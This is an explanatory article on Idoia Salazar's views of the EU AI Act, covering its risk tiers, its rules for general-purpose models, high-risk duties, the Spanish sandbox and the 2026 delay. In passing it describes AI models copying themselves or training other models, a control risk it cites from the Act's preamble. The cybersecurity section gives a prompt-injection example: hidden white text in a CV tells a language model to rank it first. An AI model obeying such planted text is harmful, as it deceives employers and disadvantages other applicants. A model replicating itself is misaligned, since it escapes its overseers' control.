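# Idoia Salazar on the EU AI Act and risk-based regulation

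## Idoia Salazar, OdiseIA and the AI Act

Idoia Salazar is a Spanish academic who writes and speaks about the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). She is a professor at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid and the founder and president of OdiseIA, the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence. Her subjects include the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act bases legal duties on the harm that a use of AI could do. It bans a few uses, allows others only under strict conditions, and imposes almost no duties on many more.

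Salazar's opinions on the Act have some standing in Spain, partly because OdiseIA was working for the Spanish government on AI certification before the law's text was final. She also has a business interest in the field.

### OdiseIA

OdiseIA launched publicly on 17 September 2019 at Google's campus in Madrid. Fundación Pablo VI, a Madrid foundation whose director general sat on the first board, described it as an independent, non-profit association in which companies, universities, institutions and individuals would watch over the good use of AI. The foundation introduced Salazar as a journalist, researcher and professor. Her fellow board members included Richard Benjamins, who led responsible AI at the telecoms company Telefónica, the computer scientist Asunción Gómez, and Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, a colonel with expertise in cybersecurity. Two senior government officials attended the launch.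 The association was legally independent, but it involved large companies and had contact with the government from the start.

OdiseIA does research, training and publicity. Punt TIC, a Catalan network of digital centres, publicised a crowdfunding campaign for OdiseIA and described its job as observing the problems AI raises, preventing or softening them, and giving a platform to good practice. In November 2020 OdiseIA started GuIA, which was meant to put AI ethics into practice, according to Panorama Audiovisual's *Arranca en España GuIA, la iniciativa que aterriza en la práctica* (2020). Fundación Pablo VI reported that OdiseIA also signed a research and training agreement with CEU San Pablo, the university where Salazar teaches.

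Regulation was on OdiseIA's agenda early. It presented its 2020 programme well before the EU had proposed any AI law, and Fundación Pablo VI covered the event under a headline to the effect that the state cannot give up regulating technology.

The organisation has since adopted a second name, OdiseIA4Good. OdiseIA (2026) calls OdiseIA4Good the "evolution" of the original observatory and lists Salazar as its president and CEO. The Spanish press still mostly associates her with the older name.

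### Government work, expert groups and a company

The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia*, lists her work with the Spanish government on a regulatory sandbox, a national AI certification seal, and the design of AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence. The sandbox is a supervised programme in which firms try out legal requirements on real systems with help from the authorities. Biographies like this one usually come from the person they describe, and official documents confirm only part of it.

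The seal is the best-documented project. Spain's official gazette, the BOE, published the contract in October 2023 (*Anuncio de formalización de contratos*, 2023). A joint venture of OdiseIA and the consultancy Deloitte had won it that July with a bid of €1,644,628, the lower of two. EU funds helped to pay for the project. The price covers the whole venture, so OdiseIA's share is unknown. The wider tender also included studies of test environments for AI systems. The sandbox work may have come from these, although the lot that OdiseIA and Deloitte won is named only for the seal.

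The evidence for Salazar's role in the sandbox is thinner. It rests on the biographies, as does the evidence for her role in designing AESIA. In June 2025 the government appointed forty unpaid experts to advise the sandbox, but the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) does not list Salazar among them. This doesn't contradict the biographies, which concern the development of the programme and not the panel that later advised it. AESIA's ideas laboratory published its advisory committee in April 2026, and the Laboratorio de Ideas en Inteligencia Artificial's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026) includes neither Salazar nor OdiseIA. Asunción Gómez, from OdiseIA's first board, is on both lists. If these lists are any guide, Salazar's own formal part in Spanish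 AI policy was larger around 2023 than it is now.

The World Economic Forum and Tech Show Madrid's *Idoia Salazar* both call her a member of the expert team of the European Parliament's AI observatory. MWC Barcelona's *Idoia Salazar* describes her more modestly, and probably more exactly, as being on the list of experts who may assist it. She also belongs to an expert group of the World Economic Forum and to Women4Ethical AI, a UNESCO network. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, she is a founding member of the journal *AI and Ethics*.

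Salazar directs a chair in generative AI at CEU San Pablo. It is one of the "ENIA" chairs, named after the Spanish initials of the national AI strategy. OdiseIA mentions Deloitte alongside the chair in connection with the GenIA awards, but doesn't make clear whether Deloitte backs the chair or only the awards.

Salazar is also co-founder and co-CEO of Raight.ai, a company that works on responsible AI projects internationally, according to her World Economic Forum biography. Tech Show Madrid's otherwise very similar biography omits this. Such a company could gain customers from a law that makes parts of responsible AI compulsory, and an association that helps build a certification scheme has a stake in certification. These interests don't show that Salazar is wrong, but they are a reason to check her claims against the law itself, which is possible for most of them.

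Salazar's other source of influence is the Spanish media, where she remains prominent. *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA* (Casado, 2026), an interview published in the regional daily *Diario de León* in September 2026, quotes her in its headline as saying that humanity will disappear, but only if it fails to make use of AI. In December, the national news agency EFE published another interview on its equality site, *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA* (Baena, 2026), which introduced her as the head of the AI observatory. Innovaspain's yearbook, *Anuario de la Innovación en España*, included her essay in a collection of views on AI, alongside pieces by the secretary of state for AI, the president of the national research council and the president of IBM Spain. Appearing in that company marks her as a recognised public expert, but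 it is not evidence of legal authority, and her comments on the Act are better read as informed advocacy than as legal opinion.

### How the Act sorts uses of AI

The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every EU country. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the European Commission, told Samila in *Artificial intelligence in Europe* that the aim was a single set of rules for AI products across the EU. He said this would keep companies from facing different barriers in each country and let the public trust the products on sale. Mazzini counts three categories of risk. AESIA (2025), in an introductory guide for companies, adds a fourth for everything else.

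**Prohibited practices** are uses that lawmakers judged too great a threat to safety, life or fundamental rights. For example, the Act bans social scoring systems, which rate people by their social behaviour, where the rating leads to treatment out of proportion to that behaviour or to harm in an unrelated part of their lives. Mazzini contrasted this with credit scoring, an established practice that the Act permits under conditions. Both turn data about a person into a number, but the law distinguishes them by the number's purpose and what happens to the person afterwards.

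**High-risk systems** are legal only if they meet strict requirements, and most of the Act's provisions concern them. A system can be classified as high-risk in two ways.

One way an AI system can count as high-risk under the Act is through EU product law. The EU already regulates the safety of many goods, including toys, lifts and medical devices, and Annex I of the Act lists the relevant laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass a check by an outside body before it goes on sale. Software that looks for tumours in scans would qualify if it counts as a medical device that needs this check.

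The other route runs through the purpose of the system, whatever product it sits in. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential public and private services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The annex names particular uses within each area. A program that sorts job applications is high-risk because it helps decide who gets work. A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only carries out a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

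The routes also differ in who checks compliance. For a regulated product, the AI check is part of the assessment the product already needs. For the purposes in Annex III, the provider (whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name) usually assesses its own compliance. The exception is some biometric systems, which need an outside assessor.

"High-risk" is a legal label that does not depend on how well a product is made. A careful, well-tested program for sorting job applications is high-risk, while a careless program that recommends films is not.

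**Transparency duties** apply where people might not realise they are dealing with AI. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Similar duties cover deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so one system can fall under more than one level.

**Everything else** is largely unregulated. AESIA gives email spam filters as an example and mentions only basic duties, such as some AI training for the people who use the systems.

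The Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, to systems built solely for scientific research, or to people who use AI in their private lives. Simple software that follows rules written by hand does not count as AI under the Act. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots.

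Member states do most of the enforcement, though the Commission handles some matters itself. Each country must name authorities that can inspect systems, order changes and punish breaches. Much of the contact that a firm in Spain has with the AI Act will therefore be through AESIA and other national bodies, which is why Spain's agency, sandbox and advisers matter to a European law.

### From proposal to law

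The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It then needed the agreement of the directly elected European Parliament and of the Council, which represents the national governments. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and the two institutions began negotiating a common text with the Commission.

Spain took over the rotating presidency of the Council in July 2023, so Spanish officials led the talks on behalf of the member states' governments. Esmartcity.es (2023) reported that the Spanish cabinet approved the decree for the sandbox in early November, while the negotiations were still going on. The decree created a legal basis for testing the rules before their final wording was settled.

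The negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023, in the last weeks of Spain's presidency of the Council. In *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a press release on the end of the sandbox, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública says Spain gave the law a decisive push and presents AESIA as the first agency of its kind in Europe. Spain's presidency gives the first claim some support, but the government is not a neutral judge of its own role.

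Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024, according to an interview about the law by ONE, the Spanish government's office for entrepreneurs. The Council followed in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Telefónica's *The European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* notes. Salazar's essay for Innovaspain says the EU approved the Act in August 2024, which conflates approval with entry into force. The Act phases in its duties over several years, and the EU has since postponed those for high-risk systems.

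These dates matter because some of Salazar's comments concern a draft and others the finished law. Her published statements on the Act are few and short. In November 2023, a month before the political agreement, she and five other Spanish specialists answered questions in *Expertos españoles abordan los retos éticos, de seguridad* (Sales, 2023), a group interview in TELOS, the Telefónica foundation's magazine. Her essay in the Innovaspain yearbook, "En busca de la inteligencia artificial ética" ("In search of ethical artificial intelligence"), dates from August 2024 or later. She also gave an undated answer on how organisations manage the risks of AI, as a member of an expert panel for MIT Sloan Management Review.

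## Why regulate uses rather than the technology

Salazar makes her fullest case for the AI Act in her three-page essay for the Innovaspain yearbook. She argues that AI needs binding law, and that this law should govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A reader could accept the first argument and reject the second, for instance by wanting direct controls on the most powerful models. The final Act includes some controls of that kind.

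### The case for binding law

According to Salazar, AI is distinctive because it takes decisions and can carry them out autonomously. People normally place their decisions in some ethical context, or can at least tell good from bad, but software cannot, "at least for now". People therefore have to supply the ethics, case by case. Because ethics is sometimes lax, she writes, more and more people are calling for stricter rules such as the AI Act. Salazar begins *Los sesgos y la manipulación lideran el lado oscuro de la IA*, an article on the news site OnCuba News, in almost the same words.

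Salazar's argument depends mostly on the move from lax ethics to binding law, but she gives no example of a company that adopted ethical principles and then ignored them. She relies instead on bias and unclear responsibility, two problems she thinks AI creates when the law is weak.

She argues that AI systems learn from data that reflect society's prejudices, and can then perpetuate those prejudices or make them worse. She says this has already happened in hiring, lending and the courts. Benjamins and Salazar García (2020) had explained the mechanism in more detail in *Towards a framework for understanding societal and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Deleting race or religion from a data set may not help much, because less obvious attributes can correlate with them. Data about one group can also mislead when a system applies them to another. Accuracy involves a choice too,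 since a system can be designed to avoid false positives, false negatives or some mix of the two, and each option affects different people. They wrote that in health, justice and transport, this choice isn't technical and may even be political.

The harm an AI system can do in a particular use is arguably a better reason for legislation than its autonomy. A program that ranks job applicants can discriminate even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

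The argument from responsibility is harder to connect to this law. Salazar says that without a clear legal framework, it can be difficult to determine who is responsible for an accident or error. The 2020 paper explains that users have traditionally been responsible for misusing a device and manufacturers for its failures, but a system that keeps learning may do things its manufacturer did not foresee. The AI Act gives companies duties and lets authorities fine them, but it does not settle who compensates a victim. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Victims will have to rely mostly on national law and on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

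Salazar seems to have put more weight on legislation over time. In 2020 she and Benjamins wrote that companies should start thinking about self-regulation, and they recommended codes of conduct for the professions that work with AI. They also welcomed the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, as a step forward. But in the later essay, the law has to go beyond voluntary ethics. No statement by Salazar from 2021 or 2022 on the Commission's proposal is known, so it is hard to say when her emphasis changed. By November 2023, when she answered Sales's questions for TELOS, she was treating law and voluntary ethics as complementary. She urged companies to adopt ethical criteria early, since the coming regulation would require much the same.

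### Why the law targets uses

Salazar writes in the yearbook that regulating AI itself would cause problems for European industry as it develops and adopts the technology. The Act therefore concentrates on specific uses that may pose a risk. Near the end of the essay, she gives another reason: the danger lies in what humans do with AI and not in AI itself, again "at least for now".

In January 2020, Benjamins and Salazar wrote that a one-size-fits-all approach to regulating AI would probably fail, because a bad decision in marketing does less damage than one about insurance premiums or a medical diagnosis. In its White Paper on AI a month later, the Commission said it wanted to promote AI while addressing the risks of "certain uses" of it, as quoted in *La regulación de la IA en Europa* (2025). ORCG's *Gestión de riesgos de la IA en España* (2023) describes Parliament's version of the law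 as technology-neutral and focused on use and risk. In *¿Regular para innovar?*, Suarez Puga (2026) says the law is organized around the risk of different applications. The drafters were also aware of the worry that regulation could hold back industry. IESE, the business school that interviewed Gabriele Mazzini, presents the law as a delicate balance between controlling risks and not restricting innovation too much.

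The best argument for regulating uses is that the same software can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A program that sorts text by relevance might rank customer complaints or job applications. A law about the technique would have to burden both uses or neither. It would also become outdated quickly, because techniques change faster than the reasons for protecting job applicants. Salazar asks for "dynamic and adaptive" regulation because AI develops so quickly.

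Salazar notes that the car and the Internet also needed regulation to prevent harm. This is a fair argument for having laws, but the car example supports regulating uses rather than the technology less well, because car law regulates both. A new model must meet safety and emissions standards whatever its buyers plan to do with it, and separate rules on licences and speed limits govern how people drive.

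Under the Act, a system's use determines whether it is high-risk, but many of the resulting duties concern how the provider builds it. This makes the Act more like car law than the phrase "uses, not technology" suggests.

### Salazar's four levels in practice

Salazar divides uses into four levels: prohibited, high risk, medium risk and low risk. This is a helpful summary, although the Act has no category called "medium risk". Spanish lawyers commonly use a similar division. For example, the title of a 2024 article by Martín María Razquin Lizarraga in Revista de Privacidad y Derecho Digital lists prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and low- or no-risk systems.

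Salazar's account differs from the Act mainly at the high-risk level. She describes high-risk uses as those that may affect a person's fundamental rights, while the Act relies on two lists. Her description is broader in that it covers plenty of AI that touches on privacy or free expression but appears on neither list. It is also narrower, because it leaves out the risk that a faulty machine might injure someone, which is the concern behind much of the Act's product route.

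CV screening meets Salazar's description of high-risk AI because it can affect the right to equal treatment, and it is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format might not be classed as high-risk, as long as it doesn't profile applicants.

Salazar gives deepfakes as her example of medium risk. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The duty is lighter for works that are obviously artistic or satirical. It depends on the kind of content and hardly varies with the harm. A fake video of a politician taking a bribe and a fake video of a celebrity selling shoes both need a label, though the first could do far more damage. Other laws, such as those on fraud and defamation, have to deal with the difference. A dishonest maker may also leave the label off.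 Ramón López de Mántaras, an AI pioneer whom Sales also interviewed, expected that courts would one day be unable to use genuine footage of a crime because nobody could tell whether it was real. He thought the problem would be hard to solve.

Recommendation engines, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees, are the hardest to fit into the four risk levels. Asked about privacy in TELOS, Salazar said that compliance with European data protection law should, in principle, settle most problems. Recommendation engines worried her more because they use personal data that people generate in daily life. She said that using this data without prior consent is an intrusion, even if the purpose is to personalise a service. She wanted more tools to make users aware of what was happening to their data.

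Parliament's text of June 2023 would have classified the recommendation engines of very large social media platforms as high-risk, but the final Act dropped this. The Act now imposes few duties on ordinary recommendation engines unless another provision covers what they do. For instance, targeting job advertisements at particular people is on the high-risk list. The Digital Services Act separately requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling.

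That is close to what Salazar asked for in TELOS, where she didn't call for a high-risk label. But her later definition seems to require one, because privacy and data protection are fundamental rights in the EU, and she had said that these engines can intrude on people's lives. If the definition is taken literally, the final Act leaves out a high-risk use. She was more likely simplifying for a general audience.

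### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model has no single use, so it does not fit on a list of uses. Gonzalez (2024), in *Tendencias Regulatorias de la IA en el derecho comparado*, quotes a Stanford research centre's description of the closely related "foundation model", which developers train on a huge amount of data and then adapt to many applications. One company might build a recipe assistant on such a model, and another might use the same model to screen CVs.

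The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by the following summer both the Council and Parliament had added provisions on them. Under the final Act, the high-risk rules apply when someone puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. A company that repurposes a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties this involves. But the Act also regulates the underlying models directly, whatever people do with them.

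Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties. It must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

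These basic duties fit reasonably well with Salazar's approach. A company that makes a CV-screening product cannot check it properly if it knows nothing about the model inside, so rules for the model help make the product safe to use.

The rules on systemic risk go further. They cover models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The concern is that one such model could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security, because so many products and people depend on it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

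A common rule of thumb is to estimate the operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trained on). Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

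A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Once a model has this status, its provider must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

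The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply.

Salazar's four levels leave these models out, although the Act already contained rules for them when she wrote. She is not known to have discussed ChatGPT or foundation models at any length. In TELOS she predicted a large increase in generative AI and said it would bring a social revolution that people would have to learn to cope with. Her one specific request was for transparency, so that people can tell when a machine has produced something.

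The Act grants much of this request. Besides the duty to identify chatbots, it requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output as artificial, but the mark only has to be machine-readable, so a person looking at an image may not see it. AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must be disclosed as such, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers can therefore still come across an article without knowing that a machine drafted it.

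The rules on systemic risk also bear on Salazar's claim that the danger lies in human use "at least for now". The Act's preamble lists misuse but also problems of control, including models that copy themselves or train other models. These dangers would come from the technology itself, and lawmakers have already decided to prepare for them. Salazar's qualification leaves room for such rules, but her summary of the Act does not.

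### Does the Act really follow risk?

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but critics point out that much of the law measures neither. The legal scholar Martin Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act depart from it. One of his complaints is that the Act considers a system's risks without properly weighing its benefits. A medical system that makes occasional mistakes might still save lives if the alternative is a tired doctor or no doctor.

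The lists can also be criticized because two systems with the same listed purpose get the same label even if one affects fifty people and the other five million. The computing threshold is even cruder. It is based on the size of a training run, which is at best an indirect sign of what a model can do and doesn't reflect who uses it. Better training methods can also produce equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold may miss some of them.

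The best reply is that a law has to be usable. A company can check a list to see how its product would be classified before spending money on it, whereas an individual risk assessment would be slower and easier to manipulate. Salazar's remarks to MIT Sloan Management Review give this reply some support, although she was not discussing the lists. She said that AI risk assessment lacks widely accepted standards and that experts in both AI and risk management are scarce. If so, a law that made every firm calculate its own level of risk would have relied on methods that hardly existed.

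The lists also allow some flexibility. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, and the Commission can add or remove high-risk uses. When it does, it must consider how likely and severe the harm is and what benefits the system brings. It can also change the computing threshold. Ebers himself thinks the authorities can correct much of the problem through how they apply the law.

This is a good defence of the lists as an approximation of risk. It is a weaker defence of the idea that the Act regulates only uses. The rules for the largest models may well be a sensible response to risk, but they apply before anyone has chosen a use.

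### Salazar's statements in 2026

Salazar's recent public comments have focused more on adopting AI than on the law's design. In the September 2026 interview with Casado, she argues that the world cannot deal with global problems such as climate change or health crises without the best technology. She emphasizes the drawbacks of not using AI much more here than in the yearbook, where she mostly discussed the harm AI might do.

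In October, OdiseIA launched the OdiseIA4Human movement, with Salazar as its spokesperson. In the announcement, OdiseIA calls for "human–human alignment", meaning that people should agree on which values to protect and what limits to set before they ask technology to follow their values. This addresses a gap in the essay, which covers people's responsibility to supply the ethics but not what should happen when they disagree. The announcement is in OdiseIA's name, so the wording may not be Salazar's.

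Salazar has consistently said that not using AI isn't an option for companies. She told TELOS so in 2023 and made a similar point in the yearbook, and OdiseIA's announcement opens with it. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to prefer rules about how people use AI to rules that might hold the technology back. But she asserts the belief more than she argues for it, and it can't apply to every use, since her essay lists the Act's prohibited uses without objecting to them.

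## High-risk duties and the burden on Spanish firms

In November 2023, Salazar gave Sales a list of the safeguards she wanted, starting with human oversight. She said AI needs technical safeguards and human supervision, especially where it could affect fundamental rights, because it can act autonomously and people always tend to trust it too much. She also mentioned discrimination caused by poorly checked data, explainability (being able to see how an algorithm reached a decision) and cybersecurity.

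The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the text after this year's changes. These articles cover all of Salazar's concerns and add three duties she didn't mention.

| Article | Requirement | Salazar's point in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Not mentioned |
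| 10 | Data quality and checks for bias | Unchecked data can discriminate |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Not mentioned |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Not mentioned |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Decisions should be explainable |
| 14 | Human oversight | People trust AI too much |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity is fundamental |

### What a small firm would have to do

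Under the AI Act, a twelve-person firm in Valencia that sells software for ranking job applicants would be a provider, and each employer that uses the software would be a deployer.

The firm starts with **risk management**. It must identify what could go wrong when recruiters use the software as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. For instance, a recruiter might reject applicants based on a ranking that was meant to set the order for reading applications. The firm must reduce these risks, test the software against metrics it chose beforehand, and repeat the process as it learns from customers.

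A high-risk system's data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Hiring software trained on the past decisions of an employer who mostly hired men might learn to prefer men. Suppose it shortlists 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 equally qualified women in a test. The women's rate is 60% of the men's. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 80% may indicate discrimination. The AI Act sets no such threshold, so the firm must choose a measure and be ready to defend it.

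Testing for ethnic bias is harder because data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The Act lets providers use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, when other data would not be enough. They must strictly control access to the data and delete it afterwards. This permission already applies so that firms can prepare before the high-risk duties begin.

The Act comes closest to Salazar's wording in its rules on human oversight. The firm must design the software so that a recruiter can interpret a score, ignore it or stop the system. Under Article 14, the people in charge should also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The employer must assign oversight to someone with the right training and authority. Spain's government approved its own AI bill in May 2026, and La Moncloa's presentation of the bill, *Buen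 uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), lists human oversight of high-risk systems that may affect fundamental rights among the main measures.

Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, nobody checks the other 380 for unfair rejections. The firm could add a random sample of low-ranked CVs to the recruiter's pile and hide the scores. Salazar was right to ask for technical measures as well as supervision, but neither she nor the Act specifies which would work in a case like this.

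The Act only partly provides the explainability she wanted. The firm must give employers enough information to interpret the results, including the software's accuracy and known risks. It doesn't have to explain every step inside the model, which may be impossible. Óscar Corcho, a professor of AI whom Sales also interviewed, said more research was needed on explaining the results of "black box" models. If the decision significantly affected a rejected applicant, they can ask the employer what role the software played and what the main elements of the decision were.

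**Cybersecurity** includes protection against inputs designed to fool the system. For example, a job applicant might hide white text in a CV that tells a language model to rank the CV first.

The firm also needs technical documentation, automatic logs and a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for keeping the product compliant. Before selling the software, it must assess its own compliance, sign a declaration and register the software in an EU database.

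Salazar expected early ethical work to prepare companies for the law, and she was largely right about the engineering. A firm that had checked its data and let recruiters overrule the software would already have done much of that work. But a firm with a fair product could still fail an inspection if it had not kept the documents to prove it. For a company of twelve people, keeping those documents may be harder than the engineering.

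### Are organisations ready?

Salazar has been pessimistic about how well organisations manage the risks of AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*, which came out by April 2024, reports that 62% of an international panel of experts disagreed or strongly disagreed that organisations are sufficiently expanding their risk management to deal with AI.

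Salazar disagreed, telling MIT Sloan Management Review that some leading technology companies and highly regulated sectors had started to manage AI risks specifically, but that most organisations were still at an early stage. She blamed a lack of risk standards and qualified experts, as well as a tendency to underestimate how complex and serious the risks are.

The result is a count of expert opinions, not a survey of companies. Salazar also co-runs a company that works on responsible AI, which could benefit from a shortage of expertise. But panellists from other fields made similar points. Ya Xu, then head of data and AI at LinkedIn, said that good risk management takes resources and expertise that not every company can afford. The researcher Nanjira Sambuli said small firms may have neither a risk team nor the money to hire one from outside.

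Richard Benjamins, who co-founded OdiseIA with Salazar, was more positive. He said many organisations were expanding their risk management because of upcoming laws such as the AI Act, though at very different speeds. His view is compatible with Salazar's, since organisations could be making progress and still have a long way to go.

The Act would probably be hardest on small firms. Without standards, each firm has to work out for itself how much testing is enough, and the few experts who could help are presumably expensive. A bank can spread that cost over many products, but the firm in Valencia has only one.

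### How much regulation is too much?

In her essay for Innovaspain, Salazar says the challenge is to regulate enough to protect citizens without stifling innovation.

Salazar's position is hard to disagree with. Companies that want to abolish the duties on CV screening and trade unions that want to tighten them could both quote it. It does commit her to counting lost innovation as a real harm, so reducing some risk isn't enough to justify a rule. But she doesn't say where "too much" begins, or how to weigh a small firm's costs against an applicant's protection from discrimination.

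In the essay, Salazar presents the Act as an attempt to protect people's rights and says that there is still a long way to go before AI is safe and ethical. So in 2024 she probably didn't think that the Act went too far.

Salazar also wants rules to adapt as the technology changes, which could mean loosening them as well as tightening them. But frequent changes make it harder for firms to plan. A firm that spends two years building a product needs some idea of which rules will apply when the product is finished.

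Critics of the EU's approach are more definite about its drawbacks. The Spanish bank BBVA's *Simplifying to Compete* (2026) calls the EU's digital rules as a whole robust but complex and sometimes fragmented. It notes growing criticism that these rules are a cause of Europe's technological gap with other regions.

The objection to the AI Act is that its complexity could defeat its purpose. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a technical file takes about as long to write for five customers as for five thousand. If small suppliers give up, the market goes to the largest ones. Employers might also go back to recruiters who skim CVs by hand, and who may be just as biased and harder to audit.

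Defenders reply that regulating AI does not mean holding back innovation. Maitane Valdecantos, a lawyer who specialises in digital law, makes this point in *Regular la IA no es frenar la innovación*, an interview by Pascual (2026). María González Veracruz, Spain's secretary of state for AI, has said that regulation can bring competitiveness and trust, though she is responsible for the policy and would be expected to defend it.

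The reply has some merit, because an employer may hesitate to buy software that could lead to a discrimination claim, and proof of compliance could reassure it. But that some regulation helps innovation doesn't show that these duties are worth their cost, which depends on how much firms spend and what they and the public get in return.

### What compliance might cost

Good data on what Spanish firms have actually spent on compliance are missing, so the available figures are forecasts. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value.

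The study behind these estimates includes a much larger figure for companies without a quality management system. Setting one up could cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year in maintenance. At those prices, the firm in Valencia would pay more for its quality management system than the average AI system is worth.

Both sets of figures predate the final law, so readers should treat them cautiously. Under the Act, procedures should be proportionate to the provider's size, so a small firm shouldn't need the same ones as a large firm. Fines are also lower for small firms. The maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the lower of the two applies to small and medium-sized companies. A firm with a turnover of €1.5 million would face at most €45,000.

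Salazar told Sales that she expected more work on public resources to help small companies, not only the big data companies, use AI. She gave no estimate of what the law would cost them.

### The Spanish sandbox

Spain's regulatory sandbox, which Salazar's biographies say she helped develop, tested the duties on real products. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025) said the sandbox would help firms comply and reduce the regulatory burden, especially for small companies and startups. In April 2025 the government provisionally chose 12 high-risk systems from 44 applications.

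Two of them resembled the CV-screening example. One, on the jobs site InfoJobs, ranked applicants by how well their CVs matched a vacancy, and the other, from Shakers, matched freelancers with business projects. The rest included a credit-scoring system, facial recognition for crowded places, and a virtual assistant that monitored patients by phone. Not all the participants were small. Airbus entered an application that answered operators' questions about their work instructions.

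The participants received training and advice on their obligations, analysed and adapted their systems, and then received support with compliance. AESIA published guides based on this work in December 2025. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública says they are meant as a practical reference until the official standards are ready. The guides address one of the problems Salazar had described to the MIT panel, but following them does not carry the same legal weight as following harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

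Eleven systems had completed the programme when it closed in June 2026, an encouraging sign that quite different products can get through the process. But this is weak evidence about the burden on an ordinary firm, because the participants had volunteered, the government had selected them, and they got publicly funded expert help that the other 32 applicants did not.

Neither of the ministry's announcements gives the hours or money that participants spent. Even rough figures for the 11 systems would be more useful than another assurance that regulation isn't a brake. AESIA could collect them in the further sandboxes it plans.

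### The Digital Omnibus

The sandbox was meant to prepare firms for duties due to start in August 2026. By the time it closed, the EU had agreed to postpone them. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify digital law. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gave CV analysis as an example of the uses affected.

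Spain then asked the public for suggestions. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Abierta la consulta pública del ómnibus de inteligencia artificial* said the aim was to make the Act easier to apply, avoiding unnecessary burdens while respecting fundamental rights. Salazar's essay describes much the same balance, and the ministry's version is equally open to interpretation.

The final law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July. It moved the start of the high-risk duties:

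- from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment
- from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices

The European Union's main justification for the delay was that the standards and guidance weren't ready and some countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The preamble says that this made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Salazar had complained about missing standards two years earlier, although she was talking about risk assessment in general, not the Act's official standards.

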